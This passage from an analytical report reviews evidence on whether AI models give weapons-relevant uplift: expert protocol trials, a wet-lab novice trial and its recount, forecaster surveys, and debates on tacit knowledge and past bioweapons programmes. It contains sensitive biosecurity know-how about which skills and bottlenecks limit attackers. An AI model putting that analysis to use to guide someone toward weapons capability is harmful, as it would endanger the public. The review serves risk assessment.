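These chances are only illustrative, because real failures aren't independent (a biologist who understands one step probably understands the next), but the pattern is still useful. Cutting the failures from 6.6 to 4.3 multiplies the chance of a sound protocol by nearly 30, yet the chance remains below 1%. A similar improvement from there would raise it to more than 10%. Several trials in a row could therefore find no complete protocol and give little sign of how close the next model is to enabling one. Even with a perfect protocol, someone would still have to do the laboratory work, which Anthropic notes is difficult for experts too.

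The comparison between models is also uncertain. People with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 critical failures, fewer than the 6.6 for people with its successor, Opus 4.6. The Opus 4.5 group could spread its 16 hours over four days instead of three, which may have helped. With about ten people in each group, a difference of one failure could also be due to chance.

In a second trial for the same system card, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to write plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Outside experts judged that no plan was both much improved by the model and likely to succeed, and they rated the results as similar to those for earlier models. In several cases the model elaborated on a participant's unworkable idea without questioning it. The trial had no control group, so the experts could only estimate how much the model improved each plan.

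Anthropic changed the design in June 2026 for Claude Mythos 5. Five teams each combined a biologist, someone with operational experience and a skilled user of language models. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but graders who examined the plans closely found critical gaps in every one. In a separate trial, seven chemists had the model and three had only the internet. Anthropic reports significant uplift for the chemists with the model, but one unusually weak or strong chemist in a control group of three could change the result considerably.

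Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two versions of the newest model in the series on 9 November, of which Fable has the stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes the system card's results from 16-hour exercises, in which no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that people would need 15 working days to reproduce the submissions without the model, compared with 8.4 days for submissions written with Claude Opus 5.5. The time saved appears to have grown, but this comparison relies on graders' estimates, not measurements of people working without the model.

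Mowshowitz agrees with the company that this model doesn't cross its higher threshold for biological risk, but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a model that did. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence, objects that most of the determination depends on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts. Only three of them judged the model's help with chemical weapons. In Anthropic's results, two of these three chemists rated Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it a 0, meaning no more useful than a textbook or a simple web search.

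Anthropic also describes its models in stronger terms than the trial results might suggest. It writes in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". This is compatible with the graders' verdicts, because a model can remove several faults from a plan, which is a large gain for the person writing it, and still leave others that would make the plan fail. The verdicts are reassuring about the plans the graders read, but they don't show how far a more persistent person could get by revising a plan for months.

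### Trained people or beginners?

Researchers disagree about whom to test. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a response to the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, argues that uplift for novices is probably the wrong measure. Trained people are closer to being able to make a weapon, so a steadily improving model will enable them to make one before it enables novices. By the time a trial finds that novices can do the work, trained people may have been able to do it for a year or more.

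Others worry about beginners because there are so many of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models are increasing the number of people who can use biological expertise. Righetti estimates that most of the people a future model would enable to build a virus lack advanced training.

The two sides are partly talking about different quantities, the size of a person's gain and the level they reach. Novices can gain a great deal and still be far from a working plan, while an expert can reach one with a smaller gain.

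The evidence suggests that trained people reach a higher level with a model's help than people with less training do. Specialists who tested Mythos Preview could consistently develop scenarios that Anthropic describes as largely feasible, while biologists without a weapons or defence background could not. In the chemical tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model. The likely reason is an observation in the Mythos 5.1 system card that users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while other users carried those errors forward.

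OpenAI's 2024 figures also suggest that experts benefit more, since their gain in accuracy was more than three times the students'. But this is weak evidence, because neither gain was statistically significant and the difference between them is even more uncertain.

Anthropic acknowledges that specialists could also have written feasible plans without a model. For them the gain is mostly in speed and breadth. More than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview on a scale from 0 to 4, and the median score was 2, meaning it gives specific information that saves an expert meaningful time. None gave it a 4, the score for insights that few experts in the world could offer. Saving time could let one person do work that used to require several specialists, which is a different danger from giving someone an ability they lacked.

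Training in one field may not protect a person from a model's errors in another. In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure* (2025; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), Esvelt asked biologists with graduate training to predict the consequences of mirror bacteria, a subject none of them knew. Mirror bacteria are hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life. The biologists with models did slightly worse than those without, largely because they believed false information the models gave them.

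The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that models harm trained people's work. Later models may also make fewer such mistakes. But the result is still a reason not to treat everyone with a biology degree as an expert. Several specialists who tested Mythos Preview felt that it helped most with the subjects they knew least about. One of them warned that this impression might arise partly because people are bad at spotting errors outside their own field, and Esvelt's participants seem to have had this problem.

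Generalists did better in two harmless exercises. In one, a test of Mythos 5, Anthropic paired biologists with skilled users of language models and asked each pair to devise a way to protect crops from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the six pairs included a specialist in plant disease. Two of the three generalist pairs outperformed all the specialist pairs, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model had made up for the difference in specialist knowledge.

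Six pairs are too few to establish that. If all six had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by luck one time in five, and this could also happen if the specialists were modestly better. No pair worked without the model, so we also don't know how far ahead the specialists would have been without it. When Anthropic repeated the exercise with five teams for Mythos 5.1, the specialists came out slightly ahead, although graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Together, the two exercises suggest that a model can close much of the gap between a general biologist and a specialist when a skilled user of the model is on hand. We can't infer from them how much a model would help people who have never studied biology.

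The argument from numbers is also stronger than the novice trials suggest. Suppose there are 100,000 trained people and 100 million untrained people, and the same share of each group makes an attempt. Raising the trained group's success rate from 10% to 20% would add as many successes as raising the untrained group's rate from zero to 0.01%. If untrained people are less likely to try, as Righetti assumes, their success rate would have to rise more to match this.

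No trial could detect a change that small, because it would need nearly 80,000 people in each group by the sample-size approximation used earlier. A novice trial that finds no effect therefore can't rule out the gain that would worry people who care most about numbers. They have good reason to support trials on trained people as well, since success rates there are high enough to measure and a dangerous change should show up earlier.

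Researchers have less often studied people between these two groups. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The biologists in its 2026 protocol trial had doctorates, and the people who answered Zhang and colleagues' written questions came from fields such as English and film. Anthropic had its own STEM fellows try to design a harmful agent with Mythos 5.1. Graders rated their plans as marginally feasible, with significant gaps, and the fellows said they had needed their scientific knowledge to ask the model useful questions.

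## Do models help beginners in a real laboratory?

A written plan leaves out much of what can go wrong in a laboratory, so a few research groups have given beginners laboratory space, a goal and a language model, and measured what they produced. The only large published trial is by Hong and colleagues. In it, models from mid-2025 didn't clearly increase the number of beginners who finished the work, although people with models tended to get further. A later study of the trial's records found that many of those who failed the task with the most disappointing results had gone wrong before they started the practical work.

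### Eight weeks at the bench

The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025 in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 39 four-hour sessions. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 people to work with models and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. They defined a novice as someone with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four fifths of the participants were undergraduates, and half studied a biological science. The 127 participants who took a test of non-verbal reasoning at the end averaged about 115, where 100 is the norm. The participants were beginners in the laboratory, but probably more capable than a random member of the public.

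The five tasks were harmless stand-ins for the work of making a virus from its published genetic code. Pipetting was a warm-up. The three core tasks were cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), molecular cloning (assembling DNA) and virus production, which used a virus that can't reproduce on its own. The last task was measuring the RNA in a sample. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions. They had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and pick materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

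Neither group could ask a person for help, because the researchers blocked email and messaging and let participants read online forums but not post on them. The model group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, with the safety filters off. At the start, these included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end, so the results mostly apply to models from the first half of 2025.

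The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, partly funded the trial and had a seat on its advisory board. The researchers consulted the Forum on the trial's design but gave it no authority over design decisions. They also registered the trial in advance and used blinded assessors, which left a funder little room to influence the result.

### The registered results

On the main measure, four people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 9.9 percentage points in the control group's favour to 6.9 points in the model group's favour. The researchers had planned for a gain of 21.6 points, so the trial is good evidence that models didn't help these people nearly that much in eight weeks.

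Results for the individual tasks were secondary measures, which the researchers also planned before they knew who was in which group. The table compares these results with the success rates the researchers assumed, based on pilot simulations, when they calculated how many people to recruit.

| Core task | Assumed, internet only | Assumed, with models | Actual, internet only | Actual, with models |
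|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 59% | 86% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

People with models also did slightly better at pipetting (82% versus 78%) and RNA measurement (10% versus 7%). None of the five differences was statistically significant.

Cloning was the only task in which the model group did worse, although the researchers had expected the largest gain there. That expectation seems reasonable, since the task starts with a puzzle about DNA sequences that someone can solve on a screen. The largest gain was in cell culture, which depends on clean technique and an eye for healthy cells. The researchers had expected almost no gain in that task.

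The cell-culture result, 68.8% against 55.3%, came close to statistical significance (P = 0.059). If models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would occur about six times in a hundred. This is weaker evidence than it may look, because the researchers used a one-sided test, which can detect only a benefit. The more common two-sided test would give a P value roughly twice as high. They also tested several tasks without adjusting for the number of tests, because they considered each task to involve a separate skill.

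Other results from the same task also suggest that models helped. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without (P = 0.025). Almost equal numbers fell short of 35 sessions, 13 with models and 12 without, so leaving them out is less likely to have biased the comparison. People with models also passed about six days sooner on average, and the typical successful person needed three attempts instead of four. Models probably helped with cell culture, although the interval for the gain is wide, from slightly below zero to 28 percentage points.

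These gains on individual tasks didn't carry over to the main measure, apparently because of cloning. Participants had to pass cell culture before attempting virus production, so anyone who passed both virus production and cloning had completed the core set. Of the 14 people with models who passed virus production, only four also passed cloning, compared with five of nine in the control group. So any extra people whom the models helped to produce the virus mostly didn't pass cloning. With numbers this small, the difference could also be due to chance.

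A few unusually able or persistent people probably account for much of the success in both groups. If passing one of these two tasks were unrelated to passing the other, only about two people in each group would have passed both, but four did in one group and five in the other.

### Analyses added later

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues added analyses they hadn't registered in advance. In one, they pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which starts from weak assumptions about the size of an effect and updates them with the data. The model lets a chatbot's benefit vary between tasks but assumes the tasks have something in common, so results from pipetting and cell culture, where many people succeeded, influence the estimates for the harder tasks. It also allows for some participants being better than others at every task.

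For a typical task of this kind, the researchers estimate that people with language models were 1.42 times as likely to succeed. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% chance of being in that range if the statistical model's assumptions hold. They estimate an 85.5% chance that the language models helped.

Pooling reverses the direction of the main result, from an observed ratio of 0.79 for completing the core set to an estimate of 1.32. The reversal is legitimate because four successes against five is so little information that results from the other tasks easily outweigh it. But the estimate depends on the assumption that the tasks are alike. If the chatbots of 2025 were good at explaining how to look after cells but bad at working out DNA assemblies, success in cell culture would be poor evidence about cloning.

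The upper end of the range is more useful for judging danger. For the core set, it is a factor of 2.35, which would raise the control group's 6.6% success rate only to about 16%. A beginner with such a model would still fail about five times out of six, even with a supplied laboratory and harmless materials.

The researchers also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each one. The model group was ahead at 21 steps and behind only at the last step of cloning. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the research nonprofit that ran the trial, reports a lead at 16 of 17 steps.

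Neither count should be read like 21 heads in 22 coin tosses, because the steps aren't independent. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the first four, so a group that gets more people started will tend to stay ahead for the rest of that task. A better guide is the chance that models helped people get further, which the researchers estimated separately for each of the four tasks. The estimates range from 81% to 96%, which suggests a real benefit but doesn't establish one.

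The counts also depend on the point in each task at which the researchers measured progress. They had registered one halfway milestone for each of these four tasks, and the model group was ahead on three.

| Milestone reached | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 64.5% | 75.3% |
| Molecular cloning | 23.7% | 28.6% |
| Virus production | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| RNA measurement | 9.2% | 18.2% |

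In virus production, the two groups did equally well on the registered milestone. The model group did better in the later count of steps, which set a lower threshold for the intermediate result.

Hong and colleagues argue that getting further matters even without a finished product, because someone who reaches the late steps may be more likely to succeed eventually. This is relevant to misuse because a real attacker has no eight-week deadline. But the trial ended after eight weeks, so nobody knows how many of the people who were ahead would have finished.

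### How people used the models

Participants with models sent them an average of 23 prompts a day and used them more than any single website. Yet in the exit survey both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. In the model group, YouTube beat each model separately but not necessarily all of them combined, because people who liked chatbots had several to choose from. The result does fit the nature of the work, because a video can show physical techniques, such as how to hold a pipette, rather than just describe them.

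Between weeks two and eight, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Both groups reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the change to the limits of the models, not to the difficulty of the tasks. However, opinions like these are a poor measure of uplift, because the model group became less confident in the models while it was doing better than the control group at cell culture.

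People who used the models more didn't clearly do better at cell culture. Use ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) over the eight weeks. The estimate leaned towards a benefit from heavier use, but the uncertainty interval included a moderate disadvantage. A link would be hard to see because people who are struggling have more reason to ask for help.

Some participants may have missed useful help. About 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a chatbot might spot a problem in a photograph that a beginner wouldn't know how to describe. METR suggests that many people may be slow to learn how to use these tools well. The number of images people uploaded made no visible difference to their success at cell culture, though, so this explanation has little direct support so far.

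Reasoning ability was a better predictor. Participants who scored one standard deviation higher on the reasoning test had nearly double the odds of passing cell culture (an odds ratio of 1.91), compared with an odds ratio of about 1.8 for access to models, calculated from the raw counts. Prior biology experience made almost no difference within this group, but nobody in it had much. Because participants took the reasoning test at the end, the 1.91 figure excludes people who had already given up.

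Participants' conversations with the chatbots help explain why cell culture and cloning turned out so differently. Participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but the models often got DNA sequences and materials wrong for cloning. People with models made their first request for materials sooner than the control group, but by the researchers' original coding they were no quicker to request the right ones.

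### The recount of the cloning task

At first, the low success rate in cloning seemed to come from problems with the lab work. By the original coding, 60 of the 77 people with access to models requested materials, and 56 of those requested the right ones. Only 12 of the 56 succeeded, so nearly four in five people who knew what to use still failed.

Rodriguez and colleagues, at RAND and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, checked this against the participants' laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 had requested several options, including the right ones, but then used the wrong ones. The researchers recoded each person by what they used in their last attempt. By this count, 27 people used the wrong materials, and another four had the right materials but an unsuitable method. That left 29 who could have succeeded.

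| People with models, cloning task | Original coding | Recount |
|---|---|---|
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Made a choice that could work | 56 | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |
| Success rate among those whose choice could work | 21% | 41% |

Sixty-five people with access to models failed at cloning. Seventeen never requested materials, and the last thing 31 others tried couldn't have worked. The remaining 17, about a quarter, chose something workable and still failed, so only their failures clearly happened during the lab work.

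Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as the maximum for the true success rate at the hands-on step. Some of the 31 would probably have failed at the bench even with the right choice. Using the last attempt could also inflate the figure. Someone who chose correctly but made a mistake at the bench might have blamed the choice and switched to a wrong one. The recount would record that as a wrong choice, although the original problem was at the bench.

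The recount also weakens part of the step-by-step analysis, because one of the 22 steps was requesting the correct materials. Anyone who requested several options got credit for that step if the right ones were among them.

The recount covers only the 77 people who had models, so it explains where they failed but doesn't measure uplift. Twelve of them succeeded at cloning, compared with 14 people in the control group. To find out whether models made the choice better or worse, researchers would need the same count for the control group. If 40 people in that group had made a workable choice, the models would seem to have made the choice worse. If only 20 had, the models would seem to have helped with the choice, and their users would have done worse in the lab work.

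Hong and colleagues found that the two groups requested the right materials at similar rates, but this doesn't settle the question because they relied on the coding that turned out to be too generous. The trial kept participants' laboratory notebooks, so it should be possible to recount both groups by the same rule.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the older models' consequential mistakes. They also found that the older models were much less reliable when the prompt was poor, and this second finding may matter more for beginners. They conclude that trials with newer models could show greater uplift.

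By a rough calculation, if all 60 people in the model group who requested materials had made a workable choice, and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have passed cloning instead of 12. That would be 32% of the model group, compared with 18% of the control group. This estimate of the models' effect is optimistic, because people who choose badly may also be worse at lab work. Cloning is also only one of the three core tasks. Only 14 people with models managed virus production, so even perfect advice on cloning couldn't have raised the model group's main result above 18%.

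The claim about 2026 models concerns their raw capability. It makes the 2025 result less safe to rely on, but it doesn't provide a new result.

### Smaller studies

An earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, had a slightly more favourable result. Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried a standard three-day exercise in genetic engineering with harmless bacteria. Five had ChatGPT's o1 model and the internet, and five had only the internet. Each participant could make two attempts.

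| Result | With o1 | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Finished within two attempts | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the product | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

The groups differed most on the first attempt, but a split at least that favourable to o1 would occur about one time in four even if o1 made no difference. Experts helped people in both groups who got stuck, which probably made the final results more alike. The groups differed by only one person on the last two measures, so the pilot adds very little to the estimate of uplift.

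Its observations are more useful. In early try-outs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak, but they found it distracting and mostly fell back on its written instructions. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. An expert would ignore that instruction, but a beginner may spend time looking for the button. The o1 version seemed to fix this, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

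The pilot at Los Alamos was too easy, and the large trial in Cambridge was too hard. Most of the pilot's control group finished, so there was little room for a model to raise the success rate. In the large trial, almost nobody completed the core set, so there were too few successes to compare. The Los Alamos researchers recommend splitting the work into segments that people can attempt even if they failed the previous one. In the large trial, people who couldn't pass cell culture never got to attempt virus production, so we don't know how they would have done.

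The British government's studies sound more worrying but are harder to interpret. In December 2025 UK AISI reported that models now outperform experts with doctorates at laboratory troubleshooting. Transformer quotes AISI's finding that novices "can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. Some novices in Hong and colleagues' study also succeeded with models, but about as many succeeded without them, so AISI's finding on its own isn't evidence of uplift.

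The same report describes models as increasingly able to help design DNA for genetic engineering, work that might now take days instead of weeks. Hong and colleagues' participants had trouble with a related problem only a few months earlier. The newer models may be better, as Rodriguez and colleagues found. But the two results don't have to conflict, because designing DNA is a different test from getting a beginner to assemble it.

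### What forecasters expect from a repeat

The large trial's results surprised most people who had tried to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe a survey of 77 people taken before the results were known. The respondents were 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

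| Median forecast for completing the core tasks | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, mainly because they greatly overestimated what beginners could do without a model. People who have done this work for years may have forgotten how hard it was to learn. But only 17 virologists made forecasts, and those forecasts varied enough that the difference between the groups could be due to chance.

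The result changed estimates of the danger only slightly. Of the 65 people who answered a second survey, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance that human action would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, 30 left it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change is reasonable after one trial of beginners, because the forecasts also covered laboratory accidents and people with training.

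When Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat in which 25% of people with models and 5% of people without them succeeded, the median estimate rose to 0.7%. Respondents didn't expect this result soon; their median forecast for the model group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat.

Those forecasts may be too low. The respondents had just learned that their first guesses were much too high, and they didn't yet know how many of the cloning failures came from choices that couldn't have worked. If newer models get those choices right, a jump in cloning success is quite possible, although virus production could still hold down the overall figure.

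Active Site says it is committed to repeating the trial. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still described uplift studies with more advanced models as future work. METR points out that most of the costs are fixed, so adding another model is straightforward once a trial has recruited its participants. The 2025 trial also provided a baseline for what beginners can do without models, which experts had disagreed about.

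METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would matter for policy. A repeat trial would need about 80 people per group, making it almost as large as the first, to have a good chance of detecting that gain from the 6.6% baseline. If the forecasters are right and the model group reaches only 7%, a trial that size couldn't distinguish the result from no uplift.

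## Is hands-on knowledge a lasting barrier?

A lack of hands-on knowledge probably stops many amateurs from making a biological weapon, but that knowledge covers several skills, and a beginner can learn some of them in weeks. How long the other skills remain a barrier depends partly on how much of them a model can put into words. An eight-week laboratory study with mid-2025 models couldn't settle that question, so both sides also argue from past attempts to make weapons.

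The philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up tacit knowledge in 1966 by writing that "we can know more than we can tell". Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak describe three forms of it in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*. Weak tacit knowledge is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't. Somatic tacit knowledge is muscle memory and other physical skill. Communal tacit knowledge belongs to a group whose members each know part of the work. A model could plausibly supply much of the weak form and stand in for some missing colleagues, but the user would still have to practise the physical skills.

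### What past weapons programmes found difficult

In *Barriers to Bioweapons*, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) argued that the right information and expertise don't guarantee a weapon. Her 2014 book of the same name compares the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, and draws on interviews with former weapons scientists. Several scholars discussed the book with her in Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016), *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*.

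She argues that a method that works in one place may fail in another because living organisms change and are sensitive to handling. Written protocols leave out many of the adjustments that made them work, so much of the knowledge stays with the people who did the work. Those people need to cooperate closely for years, which is difficult in weapons programmes because secrecy, fear and political interference keep scientists apart and encourage them to hide mistakes.

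The United States spent almost three decades on its biological weapons programme and could research, produce and test such weapons, but it never made one that suited its military. The Soviet programme started 20 years earlier, yet by the 1960s it had achieved about as much as the American one. It then expanded enormously, but Ben Ouagrham-Gormley writes that it still failed to turn genetically engineered agents into weapons. Iraq chose staff for their loyalty, and the director of the South African programme used its resources for personal gain.

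Even a rich government can lose know-how. In the early 2000s, after experienced staff had retired, the United States ran into problems and rising costs when it tried to reproduce a material used in its Trident nuclear warheads.

Vogel (2013), in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?*, makes a related criticism of the people who assess these threats. In Patel's account of one of Vogel's talks, analysts focus on written knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge needed to use it. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a case study of a former weapons plant in Kazakhstan, also concludes that money, recipes and equipment aren't enough.

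### Why Aum Shinrikyo failed with biology

Aum Shinrikyo is the closest historical case to the amateurs at issue here, although it was far richer than most of them. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and about two dozen properties in Japan, and it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The 2012 study *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, is based partly on interviews with former insiders.

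The cult released what it hoped were lethal biological agents several times in the early 1990s, apparently without harming anyone. One member nearly drowned in a tank of what was supposed to be a deadly toxin but showed no sign of illness. The cult's chemical attacks in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 20 people and made thousands ill.

Danzig's explanation depends on tacit knowledge. A suitably trained chemist can follow a recipe, he said, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab." His remarks are reported in *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank that published the study. The cult could also buy what it needed for its chemical work on the open market.

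This comparison is useful because both efforts had the same leaders and funding. But it doesn't isolate the effect of tacit knowledge, since the cult's lead biologist had specialised in viruses and was working with bacteria. Someone with more suitable training might have succeeded. A modern chatbot might also have helped, since specialists who tested Claude Mythos Preview felt it was most useful in the subjects they knew least about.

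Some of the cult's other problems had little to do with knowledge. Leaders exaggerated their projects' progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. Rosenau argues in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that a paranoid, fantasy-prone organisation is badly suited to work that needs sound scientific judgement. Even if members had used a model to identify a failed experiment, they could still have hidden the failure from Asahara.

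Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, attributes the cult's failure as much to bungling as to the difficulty of the task, and warns that a later group may be less inept. Bleek also thinks the cult faced so many obstacles that getting past one would have left it stuck at another. This is somewhat reassuring if a model helps with only one stage, but less so if it helps with most of them.

### Do failed programmes show that the barrier is high?

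That depends on what counts as failure. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist at the roundtable, objected that the book never clearly defined success. South Africa's programme, which the book treats as a failure, did produce the assassination weapons that were its main goal. Hymans also worried that a weapon for mass killing might be easier to make than a military one, because it wouldn't need precise targeting or protection for friendly troops. An accidental leak from a Soviet facility in 1979 might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had blown towards the town.

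Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that she counts something as a biological weapon only if it can cause mass casualties when delivered. By that standard the American and Soviet programmes succeeded and the other three failed. She added that the leak was an accident involving an agent still under development, and that an agent alone isn't a weapon. Her definition is reasonable, but it means we can infer little about smaller attacks from her findings. She left out a cult in Oregon that made people ill with salmonella, because its method was crude and its effects were local.

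Three failures are also a small sample. Even if they were representative of similar attempts, a true success rate of 63% would produce three failures in a row about one time in twenty. The case for a high barrier therefore depends on her explanation of why the programmes struggled, and they were so badly run that it is hard to separate the effects of missing tacit knowledge from those of mismanagement. Another reviewer, Alexander Montgomery, similarly thought the Soviet programme had too many problems to be a good test of whether genetic engineering could produce new weapons.

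If secrecy and bad management caused most of the problems in government programs, two or three competent people who trust each other might avoid many of them. But if living material is simply hard to handle, a small group would have the same trouble as a government, with fewer specialists to help. The historical record supports both explanations.

It also predates newer tools. Lynn Eden, who introduced the roundtable, asked whether the argument would still hold for gene editing, which had become much easier while the book was being finished.

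### Can the missing knowledge be put into words?

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (RAND, 2025), Brent and McKelvey argue that relying on tacit knowledge as a barrier gives a false sense of security. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a summary of the paper, explains that they define knowledge as no longer tacit once someone puts it into words. Brent and McKelvey propose breaking the supposed barrier into separate abilities and asking whether a model could explain each one.

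This is a good way to make a vague claim testable. But a beginner may not be able to act on even a complete explanation, just as reading a description of how to ride a bicycle isn't enough to learn to ride one. Researchers still have to test whether people can do the work after reading the explanation.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical example is Anders Breivik, a Norwegian far-right terrorist who built a bomb in 2011. He had no formal scientific training and taught himself from online sources. His notes describe choosing between methods and repeatedly solving unexpected problems, skills that supposedly require an apprenticeship. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than the laboratory procedures used with animal viruses.

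One success shows that something is possible, but we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many people tried. One success in two attempts would suggest a low barrier, while one in 10,000 would suggest a very high one. People who gave up early rarely leave a record, so cases like Breivik's are much easier to find than failures. His case does refute the claim that nobody can do difficult and dangerous technical work without formal training.

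Breivik's case is weaker evidence about biology because his work was chemical, and Aum Shinrikyo succeeded with chemistry but failed with living organisms. Breivik's manifesto also advocated biological weapons, but Bleek notes that no evidence has emerged that he could make one. We don't know whether he seriously tried.

Breivik also managed without a language model. If determined people can already learn this kind of work from the internet, the total danger is higher than the sceptics believe. A model would then add less for those people than for someone with the same intentions who would otherwise have given up.

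Brent and McKelvey also questioned three 2024 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. They judged the guidance accurate and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users towards a biological weapon. Their test didn't involve beginners using the guidance in a laboratory, so it is evidence only of what the models could explain to researchers.

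The later trial of beginners by Hong and colleagues makes that conclusion look premature. It used newer models and found no clear increase in the number of people who finished. But Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models had often given wrong advice, which supports Brent and McKelvey's more general point. If a failure came from choosing the wrong materials, correct advice could have prevented it.

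A study of mathematics teaching gives more direct evidence that models can put some tacit knowledge into words. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026), Cho, Funk and colleagues showed GPT-4o examples of how novice and expert tutors had responded to children's mistakes, and the model wrote down the steps the experts seemed to follow. Novices given this guidance came closer to the experts' level than novices given a method based on interviews with expert teachers.

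So the model could find something in the expert tutors' behaviour that the tutors had left out of their own account. However, the tutors worked entirely through written replies, so a record of the conversation captured most of what they did. A written record of laboratory work leaves out how a person moved and what they noticed. A model would probably need video or measurements to learn as much about laboratory skills, and the beginner would still have to practise.

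OpenAI has tried to test tacit knowledge about biological weapons with multiple-choice questions. It wrote them with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific and kept them private so that models couldn't train on them. Some are meant to have answers that only people who have done the work would know. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), every model tested beat 63%, the 80th-percentile score among biologists with doctorates, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus.

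Those scores date from August 2025, and newer models may do better. The scores suggest that models have learned a good deal of unwritten laboratory knowledge. But questions with written answers can test only the tacit knowledge that someone has managed to write down, so even a perfect score would be weak evidence about physical skill.

### How much protection does inexperience give?

Jia and colleagues, who work at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, argue in their October 2026 essay that the phrase "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They give these estimates:

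| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Basic manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for beginners, but their main claim is that the simplest way to cause harm with biology requires only the basic skills. They note that American institutions awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that about 7,500 students, some still at school, enter an international competition in biological engineering each year.

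These numbers show that many people can learn laboratory work, but most of them had teachers and proper equipment. Olvera counters in *Tacit Knowledge* that laboratory skill, including muscle memory and a memory for how things should look and feel, comes from hands-on mentorship. A student who learns a technique in a week may do so because someone corrects each mistake as it happens.

The laboratory trial partly supports both views. More than half of the control group succeeded at cell culture without a teacher or a model, but very few people completed all three core tasks. It seems a motivated beginner can learn basic skills, but completing several tasks is much harder than learning one technique.

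Outsiders can't easily check the claim about the simplest route because, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), experts keep much of the key evidence about attackers' technical bottlenecks confidential to prevent misuse. Aum Shinrikyo's history gives the claim some support, because one of the cult's problems was contamination, which good basic technique helps to prevent. But the cult had other problems, so better technique might not have been enough.

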